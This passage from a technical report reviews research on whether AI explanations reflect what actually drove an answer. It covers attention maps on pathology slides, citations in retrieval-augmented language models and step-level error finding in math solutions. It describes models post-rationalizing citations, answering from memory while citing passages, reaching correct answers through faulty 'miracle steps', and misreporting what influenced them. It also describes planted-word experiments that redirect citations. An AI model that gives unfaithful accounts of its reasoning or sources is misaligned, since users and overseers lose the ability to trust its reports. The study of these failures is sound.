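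The labels may also be inconsistent. Sixty neuroradiologists annotated the head scans, and a model trained directly on their slice labels reached a slice AUC of 0.896. Weak image features or disagreements among the annotators could explain why the AUC wasn't higher, but we can't tell which from the score alone. Errors in assembling a benchmark matter too. Harvey and colleagues found that a popular subset of 1,150 of these scans included the same scan in both the training and test sets.

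A correct location doesn't mean that the model used the right feature there. *SCALE* (2026) raises this objection to attention maps, which show where the evidence is concentrated but not which features of the tissue matter. If a laboratory circles tumors in ink, a patch inside the outline can contain both tumor and ink. A slice label is even coarser because it covers everything visible at that level of the body.

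Agreement with experts also does not prove that the parts a model marked caused its verdict. Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes acknowledge this limitation of their own method and cite earlier work in which models gave similar predictions after their attention weights were shuffled.

For many newer tasks, such as predicting gene mutations or survival from slides, pathologists cannot outline the evidence because they know of no reliable visible sign. Researchers therefore often judge whether the model's attention map looks reasonable. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, for example, pathologists reviewed the attention maps by eye, and the paper presents their approval as qualitative evidence only.

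A laboratory measurement can sometimes replace the missing labels. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues took a model that predicts a gene's overall activity from a slide and compared its maps with spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at many points in the tissue. They found that the maps can correlate with the measured activity, and describe the result as a proof of concept. The comparison tests whether the highlighted tissue is where the gene is active, without anyone having to recognize that activity by eye.

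## Language models that cite sources

A citation is easier to check than a heat map, because a reader can open the cited document and see whether it supports the answer. But this doesn't show whether the language model used the document to produce the answer.

Most systems that cite sources use *retrieval-augmented generation*. A search program picks a few passages from a large collection and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer with numbered citations. The retrieved passages correspond to the bag, and the cited ones to the flagged parts.

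### Where the comparison with bags fits and where it fails

The standard assumption fits questions that a single passage can answer, such as when a bridge opened. It still fits if several passages contain the date, but then it no longer makes sense to ask which one decided the answer.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often the evidence for an answer also appears outside the locations a benchmark marks as correct. In a benchmark of questions about long PDF documents, a fact needed for the answer also appeared elsewhere in the document in 19.5 percent of 154 questions, often because a sentence repeated a number from a chart. In another benchmark, which supplies 15 candidate quotes per question, an unmarked quote was enough to establish a required fact in 28 percent of questions. Claude, an AI model, searched for this unmarked evidence, and two human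 reviewers found that it had missed some, so the true share may be closer to a third in both benchmarks.

A benchmark that accepts only the marked quotes distorts evidence scores by penalizing models that cite equally good copies of those quotes and favoring models that cite many quotes. When Yuan and colleagues gave credit for copies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th among 91 systems, and a fine-tuned Qwen model that cited far fewer quotes rose from 20th to 4th.

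A more serious problem with the comparison to bags is that a language model can often answer from facts it learned in training, without any passages, whereas a slide classifier's only evidence about a patient is the slide. The language model's verdict can therefore be correct even if no passage in the bag is positive, so a correct answer is weaker evidence about the passages than a correct diagnosis is about the patches.

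### Support and use

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, explain the difference between support and use with a question about the capital of Germany. A model answers "Berlin" and cites a passage that says Berlin is the capital. It may have taken the answer from that passage, or it may have already had the answer and looked for a passage that agreed. The output is the same in both cases. If the model instead cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", the passage doesn't support the answer, and anyone who opens it will notice.

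They call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and helped cause it. (Elsewhere in this report, "faithful" means only that the system used the passage.) They use the term "post-rationalization" for attaching a citation to an answer that came from somewhere else. Some systems are designed to do this, writing the answer first and then searching for documents to go with it.

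A reader who wants to confirm a single fact can check it against the cited passage, whether or not the model used that passage. Whether the model used it matters more to readers who don't open every citation, because they assume the answer would have been different if the source had been different. For example, when a hospital changes a dose in its guidelines, a model that answers from memory will give the old dose and may still cite the new guideline.

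### Removing one document at a time

The obvious way to measure use is *leave-one-out*: remove a document, run the model again and record how much the answer changes. Write V(S) for the score of the answer when the model has only the documents in the set S, and N for the set of all the documents. The influence of document d is then

$$V(N) - V(N \setminus \{d\})$$

The table applies this to two documents, A and B, where V is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. It also lists the Shapley values, which average the change in V over every possible order of adding the documents.

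| Situation | Correct with neither / only A / only B / both | Leave-one-out, A and B | Shapley value, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each document is enough | No / yes / yes / yes | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Both documents are necessary | No / no / no / yes | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| The model remembers the answer | Yes / yes / yes / yes | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When either of two documents is enough for the model to answer, removing one changes nothing because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both a score of zero, rating them as irrelevant, although the model needs at least one of them. It gives the same scores when the model can answer without either document.

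Shapley values separate those two cases, but they don't distinguish two documents that are each enough from two that are both necessary, because each document gets ½ either way. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) works out the same example for two interchangeable AI models and counts the ½ as a fault, because either model could be dropped without loss. It is a fault if the goal is to find what can be dropped, but not if the goal is to find what contributed. Testing every combination of documents would distinguish all three situations, but it takes 32 runs for five documents and more than a million for twenty.

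The problem also arises with teams of AI agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which a fuller calculation credited three agents with 3, 11 and 0 points, while leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0.

Yuan and colleagues measured how often redundancy makes such a test give a misleading result. They gave models six pages of a document and kept the questions that the models answered correctly. In one run they covered the marked location of the required fact with a gray box, and in another they also covered every known copy. For the text-only model, they replaced the lines with a placeholder instead. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct.

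| Model | Fact has a copy: marked location covered | Fact has a copy: all copies covered | No known copy: marked location covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 31 | 16 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 53 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76 | 20 | 11 |

For 41 to 56 percent of the correct answers, covering the marked location made no difference, but covering every copy made the answer wrong. A test that removes only one location would correctly classify these answers as independent of that location, but a careless reader would wrongly conclude that they were independent of the document. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, and Yuan and colleagues ensured that the six pages always included a copy. Some answers also stayed correct because the fact was still visible in a figure or logo.

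More elaborate removal methods have the same problem. ContextCite removes many random combinations of text blocks and estimates each block's effect from the results. When the fact had a copy, the marked block scored only about a third as high as it did without one, because the score was split between the copies.

Covering all the copies shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used. If the copies are interchangeable, no other pattern of covering can show that either.

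### Asking the model which document mattered

A simpler approach is to ask the model which passage most influenced its answer. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and about nine web passages per question, each arguing for yes or no. For 200 of these questions, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the passage whose removal would change its answer the most, then removed each passage in turn and measured the change in the probability of "yes". The model had named the most influential passage for 26 percent of the questions.

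Random guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time, so the model did better than chance, but its reports are still too inaccurate to rely on. The test may be somewhat too harsh, however, because the passages overlap and removing one of nine may barely change the probability. If the largest effects are nearly tied, even a model that is good at identifying what influenced its answers would often name the wrong passage. Across the whole collection, the model's average probability of "yes" was 0.681 without passages and 0.688 with all of them. Adding the passages flipped 12 percent of the answers, but the shifts toward "yes" and toward "no" mostly canceled out.

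Naphade's other experiments suggest that repetition, which leave-one-out handles badly, also makes models more likely to change their answers. Passages that contradicted Llama-3.1-70B's initial answer overturned it in 69.8 percent of cases when they were rewordings of a single passage, compared with 62.9 percent when they came from different sources. Removing one of several rewordings would probably change little, so leave-one-out would assign almost no credit to the text that changed the answer.

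### Replacing a fact everywhere

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoid the redundancy problem by changing a fact instead of removing a document. They pick a number, usually a year, that occurs in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. If the model gives the false number, it relied on the passages. If it repeats the original number, which no longer appears in any passage, it must have relied on memory.

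Each model answered 800 questions. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest to 13.3 percent for the largest one tested, which has 14 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 15.7 percent. The four larger models cited a source for 89 to 100 percent of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for their other claims. A citation therefore doesn't show that the model used a source.

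These percentages depend on how believable the false year is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 4.6 percent for shifts of 2 to 5 years, 8.2 percent for shifts of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3 percent for shifts of 120 to 200 years. Presumably the model rejects an absurd date and answers from memory, even if it would have used the original passage. In about a quarter of its answers, the largest Qwen model gave both years and flagged the source as apparently wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as relying on the passage. More capable models will probably detect the change more often, which would make the results harder to interpret.

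In an earlier version of the experiment, the original year remained in some passage titles, where the model could still read it. This oversight roughly doubled the measured share of answers from memory.

When a model remembers a fact that the passages also contain, its memory acts like another document that is sufficient by itself. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could state the original value for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passages on 191 of these. Whether a model knows an answer is therefore a poor indicator of whether it took the answer from memory. Leave-one-out detected claims made from memory poorly, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.67 depending on the model, and an automated support checker did no better than chance. The best method, which compares the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages, reached an average AUC of 0.79. Even at its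 most precise setting, more than half of the claims it flagged as coming from memory had come from the passages.

### Planting words in the wrong document

The experiment that made post-rationalization well known adds words and watches the citations. Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its maker, Cohere, trained to answer from documents. They proceeded as follows:

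1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement and paste them at the end of another passage.
3. The model answers again, and they check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025, peer-reviewed version) gives an example. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, a model correctly named Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers then pasted "Carl Weathers" at the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage along with the original two.

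The model cited the altered passage in 116 of 936 cases (12 percent) when the passage came from an unrelated question. It did so in 273 of 476 cases (57 percent) when it had judged the passage relevant but had not cited it, and in 290 of 525 cases (55 percent) when it already cited the passage for a different statement.

The pasted words rarely contained enough information to produce the answer. In 57 of the 273 cases with relevant passages, the model repeated the statement when given only the altered passage. It did so in 111 cases when given the passages it had originally cited. Both numbers are surprisingly low, and Wallat and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's wording is unstable.

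The paper summarizes the result by saying that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, but this figure is the share of altered passages that the model cited. The model could cite an altered passage in addition to the genuine ones, as in the Carl Weathers example, so the experiment doesn't show that 57 percent of its ordinary citations were unfaithful.

### The controlled reproduction

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop the original citation to cite the altered passage. They added a control in which the model answered from the same passages without the planted words. Subtracting the control rate gives the share of citations that the planting caused.

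For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by construction, since removing the planted words restores the original input and answer. For passages from unrelated questions, it was 17 in 7,625. The control matters most for passages that the model already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan selected these passages because the model had cited them, so without the planted words it cited all of them somewhere in the answer. With the planted words it cited 79 to 90 percent, a rate that would look alarming without the control.

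The main test used passages that had been retrieved but not cited. The planted words drew the citation to these passages for 14.0 percent of claims on NQ, a set of real search queries. The rate was 9.1 percent on QAMPARI and 14.8 percent on HAGRID, which are also based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 percent on RAGTruth, which uses web pages.

These rates are far below 57 percent, partly because the papers count cases differently. Wallat and colleagues discarded every case in which the statement did not recur in the new answer. If they had kept every case, as Khan and Bhuyan do, their rate would have been 39 percent of 702 cases. The limit of one citation per sentence probably explains much of the remaining gap, though the two models also differ. The control can't explain any of it, because it is zero for this kind of passage.

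Both experiments show that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. They don't show that the answer came from memory, because a model could take its answer from the correct passage and then choose the citation by looking for matching words.

Some planted passages may also come close to supporting the claim. In one case, the model had said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film. Khan and Bhuyan inserted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, just after a mention of the Joker, and the model's citation moved to that summary. A model that follows the instruction to answer from the passages could reasonably cite the altered text. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies.

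### Inside a model that cites

If a model chooses citations by matching words, the matching should be visible in its internal computation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for this matching in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model for the capital of Uganda, once with the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an unrelated document of the same form. The model should add a citation only in the first case.

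They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time, a technique called activation patching. For each copy they measured how strongly the model preferred to start a citation rather than end the sentence:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{unrelated}}{\text{supporting} - \text{unrelated}}$$

The preference might be +4 with the supporting document and −6 with the unrelated one. If copying a component into the unrelated run raises the preference to 0, the score is 6/10, meaning that the component restores 60 percent of the difference.

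Many components contributed to the preference for citing. The earliest layer processes the name "Uganda" where it appears in the document, and the model carries this information over to the same name in the question. Later layers combine it with other signals, and the last layers raise the probability of a citation. Disrupting a single component in layer 15 removed more than 60 percent of the preference, but no single component could restore most of it.

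Van Dort and Heuss also restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers, by making the components that favor citing 20 percent stronger. They removed 9 of 13 unjustified citations by weakening a set of components necessary for citing. Since citations can change while the answers stay the same, citing and answering must be at least partly separate processes.

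van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow matching of names and that citing may run in parallel to answering. Their experiment is suggestive on the first point, but its design favors that result. The unrelated documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was one of the main differences between the two runs. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a better test of whether the model also checks for the fact. They also did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. All of this concerns one model and mostly single documents. With several documents per question, the same adjustment raised the share of fully correct citations from 0.1 to 2.4 percent.

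### Rewarding correct answers

Developers now train many search agents using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the agent's final answer with a known one and rewards a match. Only the final answer affects the reward, so an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage gets the full reward.

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether such training nevertheless improves citations. They compared three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model all three were trained from. They gave every model about 500 questions from each of the four sets, with the same prompt and, for each question, the same five passages. The table shows the difference between each agent's rate of post-rationalization and the base model's, in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals. A negative number would be an improvement.

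| Questions | Base model's rate | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | −1.2 (−6.9 to 4.2) | +0.1 (−3.9 to 4.2) | +0.7 (−4.6 to 5.0) |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | +4.3 (−0.5 to 9.7) | −1.6 (−5.1 to 2.3) | +3.1 (−1.4 to 7.3) |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | −0.9 (−4.9 to 3.2) | −1.2 (−4.9 to 2.5) | +3.8 (−0.3 to 8.0) |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | +1.3 (−0.5 to 3.0) | +0.8 (−0.7 to 2.2) | +3.0 (1.2 to 4.8) |

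Eleven of the twelve differences are compatible with no change. The exception is R-Search on RAGTruth, where the rate rose from 2.9 to 5.9 percent. Khan and Bhuyan's p-value for this difference was 0.002 after correcting for testing three agents on each set. Multiplying it by four to account for the four sets would still give only 0.008. However, the difference was no longer significant when they planted the words in unrelated passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer. R-Search's developers also rewarded steps of its search, but that apparently didn't help its citations either.

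The study had a good chance of detecting differences of about 7 points, a large change relative to a base rate of 14 percent or less. The results give no sign of an improvement, but they rule out only large ones. The intervals for Search-R1 on NQ and ReSearch on QAMPARI are both consistent with training having cut post-rationalization by about half.

The test conditions were also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to run their own searches over several rounds. Perhaps for this reason, Search-R1 declined to answer 42 percent of the NQ questions, compared with 30 percent for the base model. If it skipped the hardest ones, its rate would look better than it is. Search-R1 had also trained on questions from NQ. No comparison model had trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the reward caused R-Search's higher rate.

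### Training models to report what influenced them

Developers can also train a model to report what influenced its answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced CREDIT, which labels influence automatically. The model answers a question with a piece of outside information, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is X, and then answers four more times without it.

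- The information counts as influential if the model answered X with it and at most once in four tries without it.
- It counts as not influential if the model did not answer X, or if it answered X at least three times without it.
- Zhou and colleagues discard the remaining cases.

The model ends each answer with a line where it lists what it relied on, or writes "none". To create the training data, Zhou and colleagues keep the model's own reasoning and answer and replace only this line with the correct one. The data cover user suggestions, retrieved passages, results from software tools and answers from another AI.

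An error is either an omission, where the model fails to name information that was influential, or a false attribution, where it names information that was not. The table gives the error rates on user suggestions before and after training.

| Model | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
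| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B said "none" almost every time, so it made hardly any false attributions and disclosed nothing. After training, it makes false attributions and misses influential suggestions at the same moderate rate. Suppose 20 of 100 suggestions are influential. The trained model would correctly name about 17 of them and wrongly name about 11 of the other 80. It would be right about 60 percent of the time when it names a suggestion and about 96 percent of the time when it says "none".

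Many larger models do worse. On a bigger set of questions, nine of eleven frontier models named influential suggestions in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini named 71 percent of them but also 65 percent of the suggestions that made no difference.

A simple rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it can account for part of CREDIT's success, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested only answers that agree with the suggestion, where this rule is useless. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, rose from 0.49 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.68 to 0.82 for Qwen3-14B, where guessing gives 0.5. These smaller gains are better evidence that the models learned something about dependence. They also concern the case that matters to users, because a model's agreement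 independently confirms a user's belief only if the model would have given the same answer anyway.

The correct labels were essential. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the labels among the training examples, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy stayed at 0.50. Training the model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning raised the accuracy of the reasoning to 0.74, but the accuracy of the line that users read stayed at 0.50.

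Training on one source carries over only partly to others. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on tool results was 0.72 before training. It fell to 0.53 after training on user suggestions alone, because the model learned to name either the user or no source. After training on all four types, it was 0.84. The trained model also did better on long passages written to argue for a false answer, but it barely improved on notes in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

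CREDIT and the study of search agents measure different things, so the contrast between them is only a rough guide to what training can do. Nobody has yet reported whether a model trained with CREDIT still moves its citations to planted words. But unlike a reward for correct answers, CREDIT's labels describe the evidence.

The labels also share leave-one-out's weakness with duplicate evidence. If two passages both contain X and the model needs at least one of them to answer X, removing either passage leaves the other, so the procedure labels both as not influential. A model that learned this rule perfectly would report that it relied on neither. Zhou and colleagues tested pairs of sources only when the sources disagreed, so their results don't show how often this happens. One remedy would be to look for copies first and remove them together, as Yuan and colleagues do. The automatic version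 of their search closed 78 percent of the gap between covering one location and covering every known copy.

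## Finding the faulty reasoning step from the final answer

Language models usually write out the steps that lead to an answer. If a math problem has a known answer, a program can check the model's final answer, but not the steps before it. This check labels only the whole solution. Developers would like to use such labels to find the step where a solution goes wrong.

We can treat the solution as a bag and each step as an instance. A positive instance is a step with an error, and a positive bag is a solution with a wrong final answer. Under the standard assumption, the final answer is wrong if and only if at least one step contains an error.

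Wrong answers almost always come from a faulty step. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the first error in solutions by language models, and fewer than 1 percent of the solutions had a wrong answer but no faulty step. A correct answer can still follow from faulty steps, because errors can cancel. For example, if four books cost $15 each and shipping costs $8, a solution that miscalculates the price of the books as $58 and misreads the shipping as $10 still reaches the correct total of $68.

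| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Faulty steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 15 = 60 | 60 + 8 = 68 | None | Correct |
| B | 4 × 15 = 50 | 50 + 8 = 58 | Step 1 | Wrong |
| C | 4 × 15 = 50 | 50 + 8 = 68 | Both | Correct |

Solution C is a negative bag with two positive instances. The labels are also misleading about step 2, because the valid calculation 50 + 8 = 58 occurs only with a wrong answer and the invalid calculation 50 + 8 = 68 occurs only with a correct one. A learner that relied on these labels would flag the valid calculation and accept the invalid one. Simon's strategy rejects every rule that flags a part of a negative bag, so solution C alone would lead it to reject the true rule.

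Errors can also leave the final answer correct without canceling each other out. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 131 faults in the reasoning behind a small model's correct answers into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In 15 cases the error didn't affect the answer, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|. Another 22 were coincidences, like canceling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4.

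In 21 cases, the correct result appeared after a derivation that did not lead to it. Mang and colleagues call these "miracle steps". When they had the model answer without any steps, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent for the other types. The model may have memorized the answer and generated steps to go with it, much as models attach citations to facts they have already memorized.

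### How often correct answers contain faulty steps

The share of correct answers with faulty reasoning rises steeply with the difficulty of the problem. Among the correct answers in ProcessBench, experts found errors in 3.5 percent of the solutions to grade-school problems. On three increasingly hard sets of competition problems, the shares were 18.8, 32.2 and 51.8 percent. Those solutions came from 2024 models. Mang and colleagues later tested stronger models on 32 questions that their small model had only ever answered correctly through faulty reasoning. GPT-5 used faulty reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini in 12 of 25. Mang and colleagues chose the questions to provoke such errors, so typical rates should be lower.

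*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent figures for engineering problems. The October 2026 version covers eleven models. A program rechecked the arithmetic in each solution. Depending on the model, it flagged at least one wrong calculation in 0.6 to 23.2 percent of the solutions with correct final answers. Experts confirmed 171 of 189 flags. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly identical scores for their final answers, 0.988 and 0.987, but the program flagged 0.6 percent of DeepSeek's correct answers and 14.3 percent of Claude's. Claude's solutions showed about 1.6 times as many calculations that the program could read, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

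The program misses many errors, so the true rates are higher. In a separate set of 300 solutions by five other models, it found only 36 percent of the faulty steps in solutions that reached correct answers, even with a language model's help. Experts had marked 178 such steps, of which 175 were calculation slips. A slip can be tiny, such as writing 0.95300 instead of 0.95263. It may also not have affected the answer, because some models reason in a separate text that the program didn't read.

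Outside mathematics, *RGDT-Bench* (2026) tested six models on decisions that follow from written rules. On average, 40.2 percent of their correct decisions lacked the required grounds. This share isn't directly comparable with the others, because leaving out a reason is different from giving a false one.

It is unclear how fast the problem is shrinking. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning is smaller for the best and largest models. But in *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on final answers alone, and the share of its correct answers that came from flawed reasoning stayed near 30 percent while its accuracy rose.

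Ding and colleagues used another language model to find the errors, and such judges are less reliable when the answer is correct. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), models gave full marks to at most 2.6 percent of solutions with both wrong reasoning and a wrong answer. When only the reasoning was wrong, they gave full marks to between 16.6 percent (Claude Fable 5) and 74.8 percent (o1). Errors that don't change the answer may also just be harder to notice.

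### The Weakest Link method

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses MIL to train a step-scoring model from final-answer labels. Each instance is a *prefix*, meaning the question and all the steps up to a given point, and it is positive if it contains an error. This avoids having to label individual steps such as the second step in solution B, whose correctness is debatable because the arithmetic is valid but starts from a wrong number. The first positive prefix ends with the first faulty step, and all longer prefixes are also positive.

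The last prefix is the whole solution, so a model can predict the bag's label from that prefix and ignore the others. This happened when Jia, Fang and colleagues used the highest prefix score as the verdict. The trained model gave nearly every early prefix a score close to 0, even in solutions with early errors, and its scores rose sharply only at the end.

Their remedy is a weighted average in which higher scores get larger weights. If pₜ is the estimated probability that prefix t contains an error, the estimate for the whole solution is

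$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_t p_t \exp(p_t/\alpha)}{\sum_t \exp(p_t/\alpha)}$$

Each prefix's weight is proportional to exp(pₜ/α), where the temperature α controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose four prefixes score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The highest score is 0.9 and the plain average is 0.5. The weighted average is 0.89 with α = 0.2 and 0.65 with α = 1.

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

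$$-\bigl[\,y \log \hat p + (1-y)\log(1-\hat p)\,\bigr]$$

where y is 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is correct. A wrong answer pushes up the scores of all its prefixes in proportion to their weights, and a correct answer pushes them down. During each update, the method treats the weights as fixed numbers. Otherwise a prefix that happened to score high early in training would attract more and more of the blame.

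Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that only the correct prefix labels minimize the expected loss, provided α is small enough and no group of correct prefixes is more than M times as common in wrong solutions as in right ones. The second condition is essentially Doran and Ray's, with γ = 1/(1 + M). This condition fails for a problem that the model writing the solutions never gets right, because even the correct opening steps then occur only in wrong solutions. The proof also relies on the standard assumption, which solution C violates.

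The main experiments use α = 1, which is probably too large for the guarantee to hold. For example, if a wrong solution has eight steps and an error only in the last one, perfect scores would be 0 for the first seven prefixes and 1 for the last. The estimate would then be e/(e + 7), or 0.28, so the loss would be high and training would raise the scores of the seven correct prefixes. With α = 0.2, the estimate would be 0.95.

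### Final-answer labels compared with step labels

The table shows how well the method found errors in ProcessBench after training on final answers alone. A model gets credit for a faulty solution only if it names the exact step with the first error. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Problems | First error found | Error-free solutions recognized | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 51.2% | 91.7% | 65.7 |
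| MATH | 33.4% | 90.6% | 48.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.4% | 86.1% | 26.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 11.3% | 84.6% | 19.9 |

The Weakest Link method's average F1 of 40.2 was the best among the six methods Jia, Fang and colleagues trained without human step labels, but PQM was close behind at 38.1 and did better on the two hardest sets. With a smaller base model, the Weakest Link method led by more, 37.6 to 30.9. The method wasn't entirely free of step labels, since the team chose α by its F1 on the MATH problems.

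In a second experiment, the method nearly matched a model trained on step labels. Jia, Fang and colleagues took 30,000 solutions in which people had marked the first error, labeled each solution by whether it contained any error, and discarded the error positions. With α = 0.2, the method reached an average F1 of 64.3. It beat four other kinds of pooling: averaging the scores, averaging the features, attention and conjunctive pooling. The comparison with conjunctive pooling may be unfair, because the printed formula divides by the number of steps one time too many. If the software does the same, the estimate for an eight-step solution can't exceed 0.125.

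On questions from 14 fields, including law and physics, the method scored 46.0 with the same kind of labels, while training on step labels scored 49.5.

In both experiments, the label records whether the solution contains an error, which guarantees that the standard assumption holds. Somebody has to check the steps to produce such labels. The drop from 64.3 to 40.2 with final-answer labels, which take less work to produce, doesn't exactly measure the effect of changing the labels, because the base model, the training data and α also differed.

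Jia, Fang and colleagues tested the effect of misleading labels by replacing up to 20 percent of the error-free solutions with faulty ones that kept the label "correct". The average F1 fell only to 62.0. This is encouraging, but on hard problems the share of faulty solutions among correct answers can be well above 20 percent. Real cases are also less random, because an error that never changes the answer, like the wrong sign before taking |x|, gets the label "correct" every time unless the solution has another error.

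A common alternative is to have a language model complete the solution many times from each step and count how often it reaches the correct answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained on these estimates were much worse at locating errors than a model trained on human step labels, even though they had more training data. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also concluded that step labels remain particularly important for ProcessBench.

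In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judge models got better at finding the first error even though they were rewarded only for their verdict on the whole attempt. On tasks where an AI agent takes actions, the gains were 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, smaller than in mathematics. One reason is that an agent can fail by leaving out a necessary action, in which case the attempt is faulty although no step in it is clearly wrong.

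### What the theory guarantees

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcomes need not require many more examples than learning from steps. In their model, each step earns a reward that depends on the current state and the action taken, and the learner sees only the total. It picks the reward function r̂ whose totals fit the data best. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π, meaning every way of choosing steps, then satisfies

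$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

J(π) is the policy's true average total, and J with the subscript r̂ is its average total under the learned rewards. H is the number of steps, |𝓡| the number of candidate reward functions and |𝓓| the number of solutions in the data. C(π) measures coverage. For each state and action, compare how likely π is to reach that state and take that action with how likely the policy that produced the data is to do so. C(π) is the largest of these ratios. The sign ≲ leaves out a constant.

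The proof uses the fact that different solutions can pass through the same state. Let A be the total error of the learned rewards before that state and B the total error after it. Given the state, A and B are independent, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(A+B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)$$

If the learned totals fit well, A + B is always close to 0, so A and B must each be nearly constant.

The theorem doesn't help to locate errors because the constants can still be +0.3 and −0.3. If every solution has two steps, adding 0.3 to the reward of every first step and subtracting 0.3 from the reward of every second step leaves all totals unchanged. The theorem's guarantee applies to a policy's average total, which is enough for choosing a good policy, but it doesn't ensure that the step labels are correct.

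Two assumptions are also hard to meet for written solutions. The first is that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. If every error made the final answer wrong, one could assign a penalty of 1 to the first faulty step and 0 to all others, and the total would be 1 exactly when the answer is wrong. In solution C, however, both steps are faulty but the total has to be 0, and the measurements above show that such solutions are too common to ignore. Assigning the whole penalty to the last step whenever the final answer is wrong would make the sum correct, but the penalties would no longer mark errors.

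The second assumption is good coverage. Recognizing a *first* error requires a state that contains all the text so far. Only one path then leads to each state, so, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note, C(π) becomes essentially the ratio of a whole solution's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten particular steps, the ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the same guarantee requires 1,024 times as much data.

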